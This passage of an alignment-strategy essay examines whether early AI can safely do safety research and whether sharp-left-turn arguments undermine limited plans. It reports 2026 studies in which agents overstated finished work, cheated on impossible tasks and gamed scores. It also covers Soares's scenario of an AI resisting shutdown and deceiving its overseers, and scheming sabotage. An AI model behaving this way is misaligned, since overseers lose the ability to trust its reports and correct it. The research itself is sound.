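In Wentworth's typical story, early AI doesn't kill anyone, so the story mostly takes the in-window claim for granted. If an ambulance crew keeps a patient alive all the way to a hospital that has no surgeon, and the patient dies there, the death is a good reason to spend the next million on surgeons, but it isn't evidence that the crew did anything wrong.

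Slop complicates this a little, because early AI produces it inside the window. Slop doesn't refute a plan that rests only on the claim that early AI will cause no catastrophe, but it does refute one that also relies on early AI to do sound alignment research. Wentworth's point is, in effect, that the window may start at a higher level of capability than laboratories think. An AI that makes real discoveries in physics but only convincing mistakes in alignment isn't yet useful enough for alignment research.

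Leahy and colleagues come closest to attacking the in-window claim, since they deny that anyone can safely use AI for alignment before aligning it. They point out a missing step but don't give a counterexample. A developer can supply that step by explaining how to align the first system, or how to use it safely without trusting it. Critics can then look for a counterexample to that explanation.

How much it damages a plan to leave the hard problem for later depends on what the plan was meant to achieve. OpenAI's stated goal in 2023 was to align superintelligence itself, so an argument that its human-level researcher would produce only slop directly challenged the plan. Shlegeris promised much less. To persuade him to stop working on control, a critic would have to show that preventing sabotage by early AI isn't worth a fifth of the field's effort, and pointing out that somebody still has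 to align superintelligence doesn't show that.

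## Evidence on AI systems doing safety research

People who make the exit claim are relying on AIs inside the window to do the research that prepares humanity for stronger ones. In 2026, several teams tested AI agents on real research. The agents did far better on tasks that came with a score.

### Ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten common faults of language models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Chen did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so people connected with the company were testing its own model. The full paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes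 the result better.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a way to train a small open model, and wrote a short paper about the method before seeing how well it worked. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, a separate program scored it, and the agent tried again.

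For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. If a method achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving on only one benchmark. The team also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

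The agents had evidently done more than learn the tests. On all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost every fault in conversations with an automated auditor.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't see its score and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even if all 150 methods had been equally good, the top scorer would probably have scored more than two and a half standard deviations above its true level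 by chance.

The team estimates that each agent costs $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, plus the computing for training. The human researchers received $150 an hour, so one of their ideas could cost $1,200 before any testing. A laboratory can therefore get roughly 150 tested methods for about the same price.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no noticeable difference. But people had already given the most important direction by deciding which faults mattered and how to measure them.

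Another experiment came close to a round of bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the idea that a model can help align its successor. However, Sonnet was trying to raise the same audit score that the team reported. Bootstrapping also needs a reliable estimate of how safe the successor is, and in this experiment people supplied the audit.

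### What the score contributes

A score allows an agent to succeed without much judgement. Suppose that only 2% of an agent's ideas are good. A batch of 150 will contain at least one good idea about 95% of the time, and the agent can use a reliable score to find it. If the agent has no score and can't tell which idea is best, it will do no better than choosing at random, and its chance of success falls to 2%.

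The same caution applies to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Their agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is an open problem in alignment, but the team could measure the strong model's performance and let the agents work on improving it.

Much of the work a plan needs at the end of the window has no such measure. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Whether a powerful model will behave well when it could do serious harm is a fuzzy question. Researchers can only measure something related, such as honesty in a test, and then judge how much they can infer from it about the real question. An agent can become very good at raising the test score without having to make that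 judgement.

The Anthropic experiment also depended on having several benchmarks for each fault. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so developers would need a varied set of benchmarks for each new fault.

Agents might eventually build the measures themselves. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) had nine AI agents design compact tests of coding, office work and reasoning. The agents repaired many of their mistakes during trials, but their finished tests could still cut answers short, run out of budget or let a few questions decide the whole score. Zhang and colleagues could compare the tests with 14 established benchmarks, but researchers measuring a new alignment failure would have no such benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in an AI-made measure would spread to all the research that relied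 on it.

### Six days on an open question

In July 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues from universities and the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents on research without a score (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

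One question, fairly close to safety research, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and enough processor time to run serious experiments.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. They thought the experiments were poorly chosen and the writing was very hard to follow. The second agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

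The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

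The agents made poor decisions when those ideas ran into trouble. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and never fundamentally changed course in the remaining 110 hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

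A second run of the tables question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems, so the original software is less likely to have been to blame. Kirgis and colleagues had only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the organisers also disclosed that they were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do AI research. The results apply to mid-2026 models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

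Later in the year, other researchers tried different ways of judging open-ended work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers rated five papers by AI agents. Their average marks out of 5 were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.3 and 2.0 for clarity. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern, though ratings by AI reviewers are weaker evidence than the judgments of experts who have spent months on the question.

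*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a benchmark of 15 open problems in which an agent receives a scientist's paper, code and data and tries to extend the work. An AI grader then answers specific questions based on the scientist's conditions for success, along with a separate list meant to catch work that isn't credible. This makes some open research easier to score, but only where a scientist can say in advance what success would look like, which someone working on the alignment of superintelligence may not yet be able to do.

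### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI was more optimistic about its own systems. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements.

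The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have succeeded without help at fewer than 40%. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since interns have supervisors, but it falls far short of an alignment MVP, which could do every part of alignment research as well as top experts.

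These figures also leave out much of the work that is hardest to check. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose true outcome it could determine. A conceptual argument about whether a future model is safe would rarely qualify. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. The figures cover OpenAI's research in general, so they don't show how much the agents contributed to safety.

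These figures provide real support for a plan that requires AIs to run experiments for human safety researchers. They provide much less support for handing the research itself over to AIs, because OpenAI's staff were still making the decisions that the AIs would have to take over.

### Work that looks finished

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a less flattering account of working with AI agents in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. He found that the models often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished.

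For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. The model described this as an "additive approach", which made it sound like a sensible design choice. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it told him it hadn't.

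On another occasion, Greenblatt asked a model to combine several agents' solutions to the same problem. One solution blatantly cheated, but the model didn't point this out until he asked. Using another AI as a reviewer helped, although a cheating agent's write-up could persuade the reviewer too. Greenblatt designed checks for two related problems and estimates that the checks solved about 80% of one and 50% of the other. Designing them required his own judgement.

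This testimony from an experienced user is good evidence that such behaviour happens, and the detail helps us understand how people miss it. But he didn't collect a representative sample of tasks, and he was often pushing the models to their limits. He also changed the kind of work he was doing at about the time he moved from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, so he couldn't easily compare the two models. Other people told him about similar problems, though some found OpenAI's coding agent less prone to overselling its work.

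Greenblatt expected quick progress on the problems that are easiest to notice. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer may be almost as hard as producing it. After a handoff, an AI would have to do those tasks well.

His experience fits the prediction, made by Wentworth and by Bowkis and colleagues, that AI research gets worse as it becomes harder to check. The contrast between the Anthropic experiment and the one by Kirgis and colleagues also fits, since both used Opus 4.8. The model beat the human ideas when it had a score to improve, but produced two papers that the experts rejected when it didn't.

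That comparison doesn't prove that the score made the difference, because the open questions were also broader and may have been harder. A better test would give agents the same ten faults but hide the scores, ask them to choose their best method, and score it afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related approach, using tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. Researchers could then make checking harder while keeping the task the same.

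The two rejected papers also differ from the slop that worries Wentworth, because they didn't look right to their readers. But those readers had spent months on the same questions, and nobody will have that advantage when judging a proposal for aligning a superintelligence. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

### Inability, training and sabotage

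An AI might produce poor safety research because it can't do any better. Or its training may have rewarded work that looks good to a grader, whether or not it is good. Or the AI may be scheming and doing bad work on purpose.

The cause affects what developers should do next. If the problem is inability, a more capable model should help, although it will be closer to the upper edge of the window. If the problem is training, a more capable model might just make its bad work more convincing, so developers need better ways to grade that work. Until they have them, as Greenblatt points out, they need a more capable and therefore riskier model to get the same amount of useful work. If the AI is scheming, a more capable model will be better at hiding what it is doing.

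The agents' problems in the study by Kirgis and colleagues seem to come mostly from inability. The team read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. Pilot runs without extended reasoning had also produced worse papers, as we would expect if the agents were struggling with the work. But the collaborators disagreed about the details, and some thought that settling early for a negative result resembled reward hacking, where a model gets credit without doing what people wanted.

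Impossible tasks separate inability from dishonesty more clearly. Every model will fail them, but inability doesn't explain why a model would cheat or claim success instead of admitting failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

Greenblatt thinks the main cause of what he saw is that training rewards the wrong thing on tasks that are hard to grade. A model could often identify a problem as soon as he asked, which supports his view because it suggests that the model had the ability to notice. He doesn't think these models were sabotaging his work, and he admits that in many of his examples he couldn't tell a lack of ability from misaligned behaviour.

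The Anthropic experiment provides some evidence for the same explanation. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a plan that broke the rules. These agents cheated to raise their scores, whereas a saboteur would try to leave the fault in place while the score went up. The unseen benchmarks and the audits make that kind of sabotage unlikely for the ten faults, but they don't rule out hidden problems elsewhere in the trained models. OpenAI's intervention figures don't help distinguish between the explanations, because people might have stepped in for any of these reasons.

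None of these studies could rule out sabotage by a more capable model. A scheming AI would have little reason to spoil a paper about tables of data when it could wait to sabotage research on its own successor. To look for sabotage, researchers could test whether a model does worse on questions where it would gain from a wrong answer than on equally hard questions where it wouldn't. They would also have to keep the model from realising why they were asking.

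## Sharp left turn arguments and stories that skip the window

The agents in these studies were weak enough for researchers to supervise and correct. If AI improves a little at a time, developers may work with several generations that are more useful but still controllable. Some critics expect capability to leap past that stage. Others expect developers to reach it, but think whatever kept those AIs safe will fail soon afterwards. Both groups often cite Soares's idea of a sharp left turn.

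### Soares's argument

Soares set out the idea in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), shortly before his survey of alignment plans. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. At some point, a developer will train an AI that performs well far outside anything it trained on. It will master subjects like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself.
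2. This is likely because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan effectively.
3. Those lessons leave open what the AI aims at, and nothing comparable pulls its aims towards the ones its developers want.
4. Whatever it aims at, an AI that plans well will usually have reason to stop people from shutting it down or restricting it.
5. So as its abilities spread to new areas, the habits that developers trained into it for safety will give way.

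Soares pictures capability as a well that AI systems slide into from many directions. He sees no similar well for alignment, and he thinks sliding into the capability well tends to break whatever alignment a system had.

He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. It teaches them to pursue goals written in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine everything in Minecraft. The AIs also give good answers to moral questions, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one AI takes the sharp left turn. It still judges situations accurately, as it learned in training, but it no longer accepts shutdown and starts deceiving the staff when that is useful.

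His main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and hunger and sexual desire helped them do it. Their descendants eventually became clever enough to understand reproduction and make it their goal, but they invented condoms instead. Meanwhile their abilities went far beyond anything natural selection had favoured, and people landed on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

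Soares also uses humans as evidence that the change will be sharp. Some people tell him that a government or other large organisation would already have a slightly weaker AI, which would stop any single system from taking control of the future. He answers that humans suddenly changed trends such as how fast and high animals could travel and how much cargo they could carry. He lists some common objections but declines to argue the point further, so his essay offers little more than one historical case as evidence that the change will be sudden.

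A long record of good behaviour would not reassure him much. He expects AIs to do better and better on tests of alignment before the turn, which he thinks will create a false sense of security. He admits that this leaves sceptics with little reason to change their minds until it is too late, and says he doesn't find that convenient. A better technical understanding of intelligence could persuade him that he is wrong. Seeing AIs pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn could also persuade him, although he can't yet say which levels.

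### Whether anything has to be sudden

Most of this argument doesn't depend on speed. If AI took ten years to go from writing good code to mastering bioengineering, its abilities could still generalise better than its alignment. Soares also says in a footnote that the turn doesn't have to involve an AI improving itself. Humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

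*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, makes a similar case without any jump. Suppose an AI has wrongly learned that the answers to logarithm problems almost always start with a 2. If it uses such an answer to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the model will work badly, and the AI can trace the mistake and correct it. Now suppose its training rewarded flattery, and it came to want people to depend on it psychologically. It may notice this desire, but its code will compile whether or not it has the desire, so it will decide whether to keep it based on what it already wants.

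The essay adds that developers can make a model more capable almost by accident. If someone means to train a model on weather data but uses Spanish Wikipedia instead, the model will still learn a lot. A similar mistake with data about values can easily teach it the wrong values.

This asymmetry seems real, but it matters less while people can still supervise an AI and recognise what is wrong with it, because they can then correct what the world doesn't. The essay's main concern is whatever mismatch remains when that supervision ends or stops working. This is an objection to what later systems inherit from a limited plan, which could still keep weaker AIs safe in the meantime.

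*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) splits Soares's idea into three main claims and two optional ones, which makes it easier to see which parts matter to a plan with a capability window.

| Claim | What it would mean for a limited plan |
|---|---|
| Capabilities generalise to many areas | Little by itself, since AI that is useful for research must generalise too |
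| Optional: they all generalise at the same time | Useful and dangerous abilities may arrive together, leaving a narrow window or none |
| Optional: they do so in a sudden transition | Developers may skip the window or leave it without warning |
| Alignment techniques that worked before now fail | Methods from inside the window may not protect anyone above it |
| People can't prevent the transition or align the AI during it | Either they don't notice in time, or they notice and can't find a solution |

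The optional claims raise the risk, but the threat doesn't depend on them, so someone can reject sudden jumps and still think today's techniques will fail on later systems.

Krakovna and colleagues also suggested ways a jump could happen. An AI might improve at many skills but lack one it needs to use them well, and then acquire it. For example, it might come to understand that it is an AI in training and start using everything else it knows to plan accordingly. Or it might discover a faster way of thinking, so that the same computing power produces a week's worth of thought instead of a day's. Developers could also give it a lasting memory, and its knowledge could build up until it passes a critical point.

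These mechanisms are specific enough that developers could look for them, for instance by comparing a model's performance with and without memory before wide release. None of the mechanisms determines how large the jump would be or how capable the AI would be when the jump began.

### Human evolution as evidence

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argued that humans made their leap in capabilities for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture let each generation build on what the last had learned, so knowledge could accumulate much faster than genes could change.

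Pope roughly estimates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution takes to make one. On that estimate, even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Pope says AI developers would have to do three strange things to repeat the human case. They would have to build a learning process inside another one and leave human values out of its objective, give the inner process about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer one, and then let it run unsupervised. He compares the human case to a car company, run by insane space clowns, that uses landmines as hubcaps. That company's cars explode, but other manufacturers have no reason to expect theirs to.

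Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, so he sees no vast unused resource for an AI to unlock suddenly. He also points out that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

Since Pope wrote this, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, which is a little more like one learning process inside another. But these models are first trained on a great deal of human writing, and developers can grade the reasoning as well as the result. The models are still far from meeting Pope's three conditions.

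A commenter on Pope's essay objected that many animals pass on what they learn, for example when their young imitate them, yet none has built a civilisation. Pope replied that these animals already pass on about as much as they can this way. Each generation gets a fixed advantage beyond what its genes provide, while human culture keeps growing.

The same commenter suggested that a small change could still have had a sudden effect. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects slightly fewer than one other person on average, but it becomes an epidemic if that number rises slightly above one. The spread of ideas among humans may have crossed a similar threshold. AI could cross one too, but we would need a reason to think that the threshold lies near the capability window.

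Zvi Mowshowitz thought Pope had gone too far by saying that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he objected that the same standard would rule out most arguments from history, because the causes never match exactly. One reply to Mowshowitz was that the clown example was meant to show that two cases can look alike and have completely different causes.

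I think both have a point. Humans show that a mind can acquire abilities far beyond those it was shaped for without adopting the goal that shaped it. They tell us much less about how big a step to expect from one AI model to the next, and a story that skips the window needs evidence about the size of that step.

Pope thinks rapid progress could happen if AIs speed up AI research or gather new training data for themselves, though he expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans. A commenter asked him whether one group's training run could produce importantly new abilities, perhaps because of a better algorithm. Pope first answered that he didn't expect any developer to suddenly have 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than its predecessors. The commenter called this a straw man, and Pope agreed that jumps from other causes were more likely. His argument therefore removes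 one reason to expect a jump but doesn't refute the others.

### Byrnes's demigod

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, also dislikes the usual comparison with evolution. But in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) he argues that Pope left out part of what makes human progress possible. People generate and share ideas, but they also pick out the good ones and build on them without limit.

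Byrnes's example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new information. They can often tell whether an idea makes sense even without a computer to check their proofs. People use the same sort of judgement in law, business and military strategy, where no computer could check the answer.

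In January 2025, Byrnes didn't think any publicly available AI could do all this to a significant degree. He uses "sharp left turn" to mean the transition to AI that can. His assessment of the models is now old, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in July 2026 still had trouble choosing between ideas.

Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to pass on their genes, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain. She tests them in the Africa of the time, makes some adjustments, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, their brains are about the same, but they play video games, use hormonal birth control, and take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them.

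Ev resembles an AI developer more than natural selection does, because she plans her design and tests it. She still draws the wrong conclusions from her tests, because humans later invent things that didn't exist when she ran them. Byrnes thinks AI developers could have the same problem even if AI never redesigns itself. An AI that keeps figuring things out will keep giving itself new options, and developers can't test how it will respond to options nobody has thought of.

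The most obvious difference is that Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their AIs, look inside them and step in. Byrnes accepts that supervision could matter a great deal, but he doubts that people can stay involved in every step once AIs can make open-ended progress by themselves.

He would bet that the transition takes longer than a single training run. It might take a couple of years, although he expects people to waste that time. His version of the sharp left turn therefore doesn't require AI to skip the window overnight.

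Byrnes has another reason to doubt that there is a useful window. He accepts that AI tools might make alignment researchers, say, 50% more productive before the transition. But he thinks AIs that make them ten times more productive, or replace them, will need the same abilities that make AI dangerous. He therefore calls relying on such AIs to prepare for the transition a "chicken-and-egg error". This is a serious objection to handing alignment research over to AIs entirely, but a much weaker one to a plan that needs only a modest boost to human research.

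### The opposite view

Some researchers think alignment will generalise *farther* than capabilities. Byrnes attributes this view to Pope and Beren Millidge, who defended it in 2024. They point out that it is usually easier to know what people want than to know how to achieve it. For example, Byrnes knows he is against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. An AI could similarly learn human preferences about things that neither it nor anyone else can do yet.

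As more practical evidence, Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven capability advances, which make 88 pairs, and expects that no advance would ruin any technique. For example, a new design might make developers adjust how they train a model with human feedback, but he thinks ordinary engineering would be enough. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure. He also proposes that researchers pick pairs at random and test how much the advance interferes with the technique.

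This test is useful for a limited plan because developers can run it inside the window. But all eleven advances on his list leave humans doing most of the research. Good results would be strong evidence about the next such advance and weaker evidence about an AI that can make open-ended discoveries.

People also disagree about whether evolution failed to align humans. Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that it succeeded. As Byrnes summarises the case, humans haven't gone extinct, most of us still want children, and our descendants may yet settle the universe. He answers that we can't know whether Ev would be pleased, since she is fictional and we can give her whatever goals we like. To him, what matters is that she would be surprised.

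He thinks the two sides start from different assumptions. If an AI is robustly motivated to be helpful, that motive can guide it in many new situations. The pessimists doubt that developers will have instilled such a motive, and think the AI's own discoveries will expose the flaws in its motives.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay was more hopeful, arguing that developers give AIs a far more detailed account of human values than Ev gave humans, and that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, techniques that work on one will probably work on the next. Byrnes replied that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them bigger brains. Steady gains from larger models may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when AIs start learning by themselves.

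Both sides could be right about different stages. Alignment might carry over well through many small improvements while people are watching, then fail when AIs make discoveries faster than people can follow. In that case, nearly all the evidence from inside the window would favour the optimists, but developers would still need a separate argument for continuing past the window.

### From human level to superintelligence

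*The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts less weight on what happens when abilities first generalise. It argues that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long, and MIRI expects superintelligence to follow quickly once AI is as general as a human.

Like Yudkowsky, MIRI cites the game of Go. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, trained from scratch, far surpassed every human player in three days.

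MIRI also points to the advantages of computer hardware over brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, so human brains couldn't easily grow larger, while a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. People can also redesign software quickly, and an AI might learn to redesign itself.

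These are good reasons to think that human level is not a natural stopping point. Go is a weaker guide to how long AI will take to pass human level in research, because a Go program gets an exact result at the end of every game. Byrnes makes the same point about AlphaZero.

Passing through a level quickly is also different from skipping it. AlphaGo Zero must have passed through very different strengths during its three days of training. Its developers could have saved a version about as strong as a good amateur and worked with it for years. Such rapid progress gives developers very little time unless they stop, but it doesn't prevent them from having a model inside the window.

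Yudkowsky and Soares made their case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Some reviewers objected that the book assumes a discontinuity. They thought that if AI improved gradually, developers could learn from the failures of weaker AIs and correct their methods before a mistake could kill everyone.

*The Problem*, which MIRI wrote independently of the book and which Yudkowsky and Soares also reviewed, gives an answer that doesn't require a sudden jump. MIRI argues that we learn little about what an AI would do with a real chance of taking over by watching how it behaves without one. Similarly, we learn little about whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know we are watching. However slowly capability increases, there will be a first AI with a real chance of taking over, and developers can't safely test their methods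 on it beforehand.

I find this a convincing argument that danger doesn't require a discontinuity, but the size of the last step still matters. If progress is gradual, the first AI that could take over will be only slightly more capable than one that developers have studied for months, whereas after a sudden jump it may be nothing like its predecessors. A critic who drops the claim that capability will jump still has an argument, but can no longer assume that what developers learned earlier is useless.

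### Where a jump begins

Suppose AI becomes useful enough for a plan at 70 on a 100-point capability scale and able to disempower humanity at 85. The capability level at which a critic's story starts determines whether it refutes the plan and, if so, which part.

If one model scores 60 and the next scores 95, developers never have a model in the window. The claim that the plan works in the window may still be true, since it might have worked on a model that scored 75, but the plan achieves nothing because developers never get to use it.

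Before a jump from 75 to 95, developers have some useful AI. They might have spent a year using it to secure their computers and study how models behave. This story is an objection to the stopping claim, because the developers pass the upper edge of the window before they are ready. The jump also cuts their preparation short, since they never get the more useful models between 75 and 85.

In other stories, capabilities rise gradually. Models score 82, 84, 86 and 88, and the developers know roughly how capable each model is. They continue past 85 because they believe their research inside the window has made it safe to do so, but at 95 their methods fail. The plan kept the earlier AIs safe, and nobody passed the limit by accident, so the story counts only against the exit claim. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* could support a story of this kind.

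Soares's OpenMind story could be any of these, because he doesn't say whether the company's AIs were good enough to help with safety research before the turn, or how long the turn took. Those omissions are reasonable in an essay about why alignment is hard, but anyone who uses the story against a limited plan needs to fill in the details, because a defender would have to answer each version differently.

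### How large the steps are

We can estimate how easily developers might miss the window with a simple model. Let each new AI be *s* points more capable than the last, and let the window be *w* points wide. If we have no idea where the window falls between one model and the next, the chance that some model lands inside it is

P = min(1, *w*/*s*).

In the example above, *w* is 15. With steps of 20, the bottom of the window could lie anywhere in the 20-point gap between two models. The next model lands inside the window if it is less than 15 points above the bottom, which is true for 15 of those 20 positions, or 75%. If the steps are smaller than the window, at least one model lands inside.

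| Step between models | Chance that a model lands in the window | Average distance of the first model above the upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100% | 5 points |
| 20 points | 75% | 10 points |
| 60 points | 25% | 30 points |

The points are arbitrary, and the chance of a skip depends only on the size of a step relative to the window. A critic can therefore argue that a skip is more likely by arguing that steps are larger or the window is narrower. Larger steps also carry developers farther past the window's upper edge (last column), so even a laboratory that has used the window well may next face an AI very unlike the ones it has studied.

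Real progress might be mostly smooth with one big jump, but even if that jump is certain to come, it may not skip the window. Suppose a single jump of 60 points is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 100, and all the other steps are small. The jump clears the whole window only if it starts between 25 and 70, which has a 45% chance of happening. It has a 15% chance of starting inside the window. In the remaining cases, it ends inside or below the window, or starts above it.

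A critic could reply that a jump is more likely to start at some points than others. If the cause is AI speeding up AI research, for example, the jump will start when AI becomes good at that research. Carlsmith worries that this will happen well before AI can do much for safety. If it happened at 50 and set off a 60-point jump, the jump would skip the window. This argument is much better than merely saying that a jump is possible, because it gives a reason for the jump to start at a point from which it could skip the window.

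Developers can also make the steps smaller. If a new training method looks unusually powerful, they can try it with less computing power first, or save and test versions of the model throughout the run. This could turn one 60-point step into six steps of 10. These measures would help much less if the jump came after training, perhaps because a model with a lasting memory started learning quickly while people were using it. Smaller steps also take longer, and a laboratory in a race may be unwilling to accept the delay.

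### What a story about a jump has to supply

A critic who uses a jump in capability to argue against a plan meant only for earlier systems has to explain what causes the jump, how capable the AI is when the jump starts, and how far it goes. The critic also has to give some reason to expect the jump.

A critic might say that an AI will suddenly understand its own situation and start using all its other skills more effectively. That would be a cause for a jump in capability, but the critic still has to explain why it would happen to an AI that isn't yet useful for safety research, and why it would make the AI too capable for people to contain. The change might just turn a mediocre research assistant into a good one, which would put it inside the window.

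Soares expects general reasoning to carry AI to the point of threatening the world, but he is much less specific about where the jump starts. Byrnes is clearer about what AI has to learn before the turn, but he doesn't insist that the turn will happen quickly. MIRI gives reasons for rapid progress beyond human level, which matter most if AI has already reached the window. Someone could combine these arguments into a story that skips the window, but none of them establishes that story alone.

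How likely the jump has to be depends on what the plan claims. If the plan guarantees that the window will exist and that developers will be able to use it, one coherent story in which AI skips the window is enough to refute that guarantee. ARC's researchers held themselves to that kind of worst-case standard. If the plan openly assumes no large jumps, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does, the critic has to show that the assumption is too risky.

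Most limited plans promise only to improve the odds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% without a plan, and the plan would cut it to 20% if some model lands in the window. With a 75% chance of that, the overall risk is

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%.

The plan would be well worth having even if the critic is right that AI could skip the window. If the chance of AI landing inside the window were only 25%, the plan would still lower the risk from 40% to 35%.

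That calculation assumes that developers would build the same AIs with or without the plan. If they would otherwise have waited, and waiting would have kept the risk at 10%, a plan that gave them the confidence to go ahead would raise the risk to 25%. A critic who can show that the plan would have this effect doesn't need to prove that a jump is likely.

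## How fast measured capabilities cross a window

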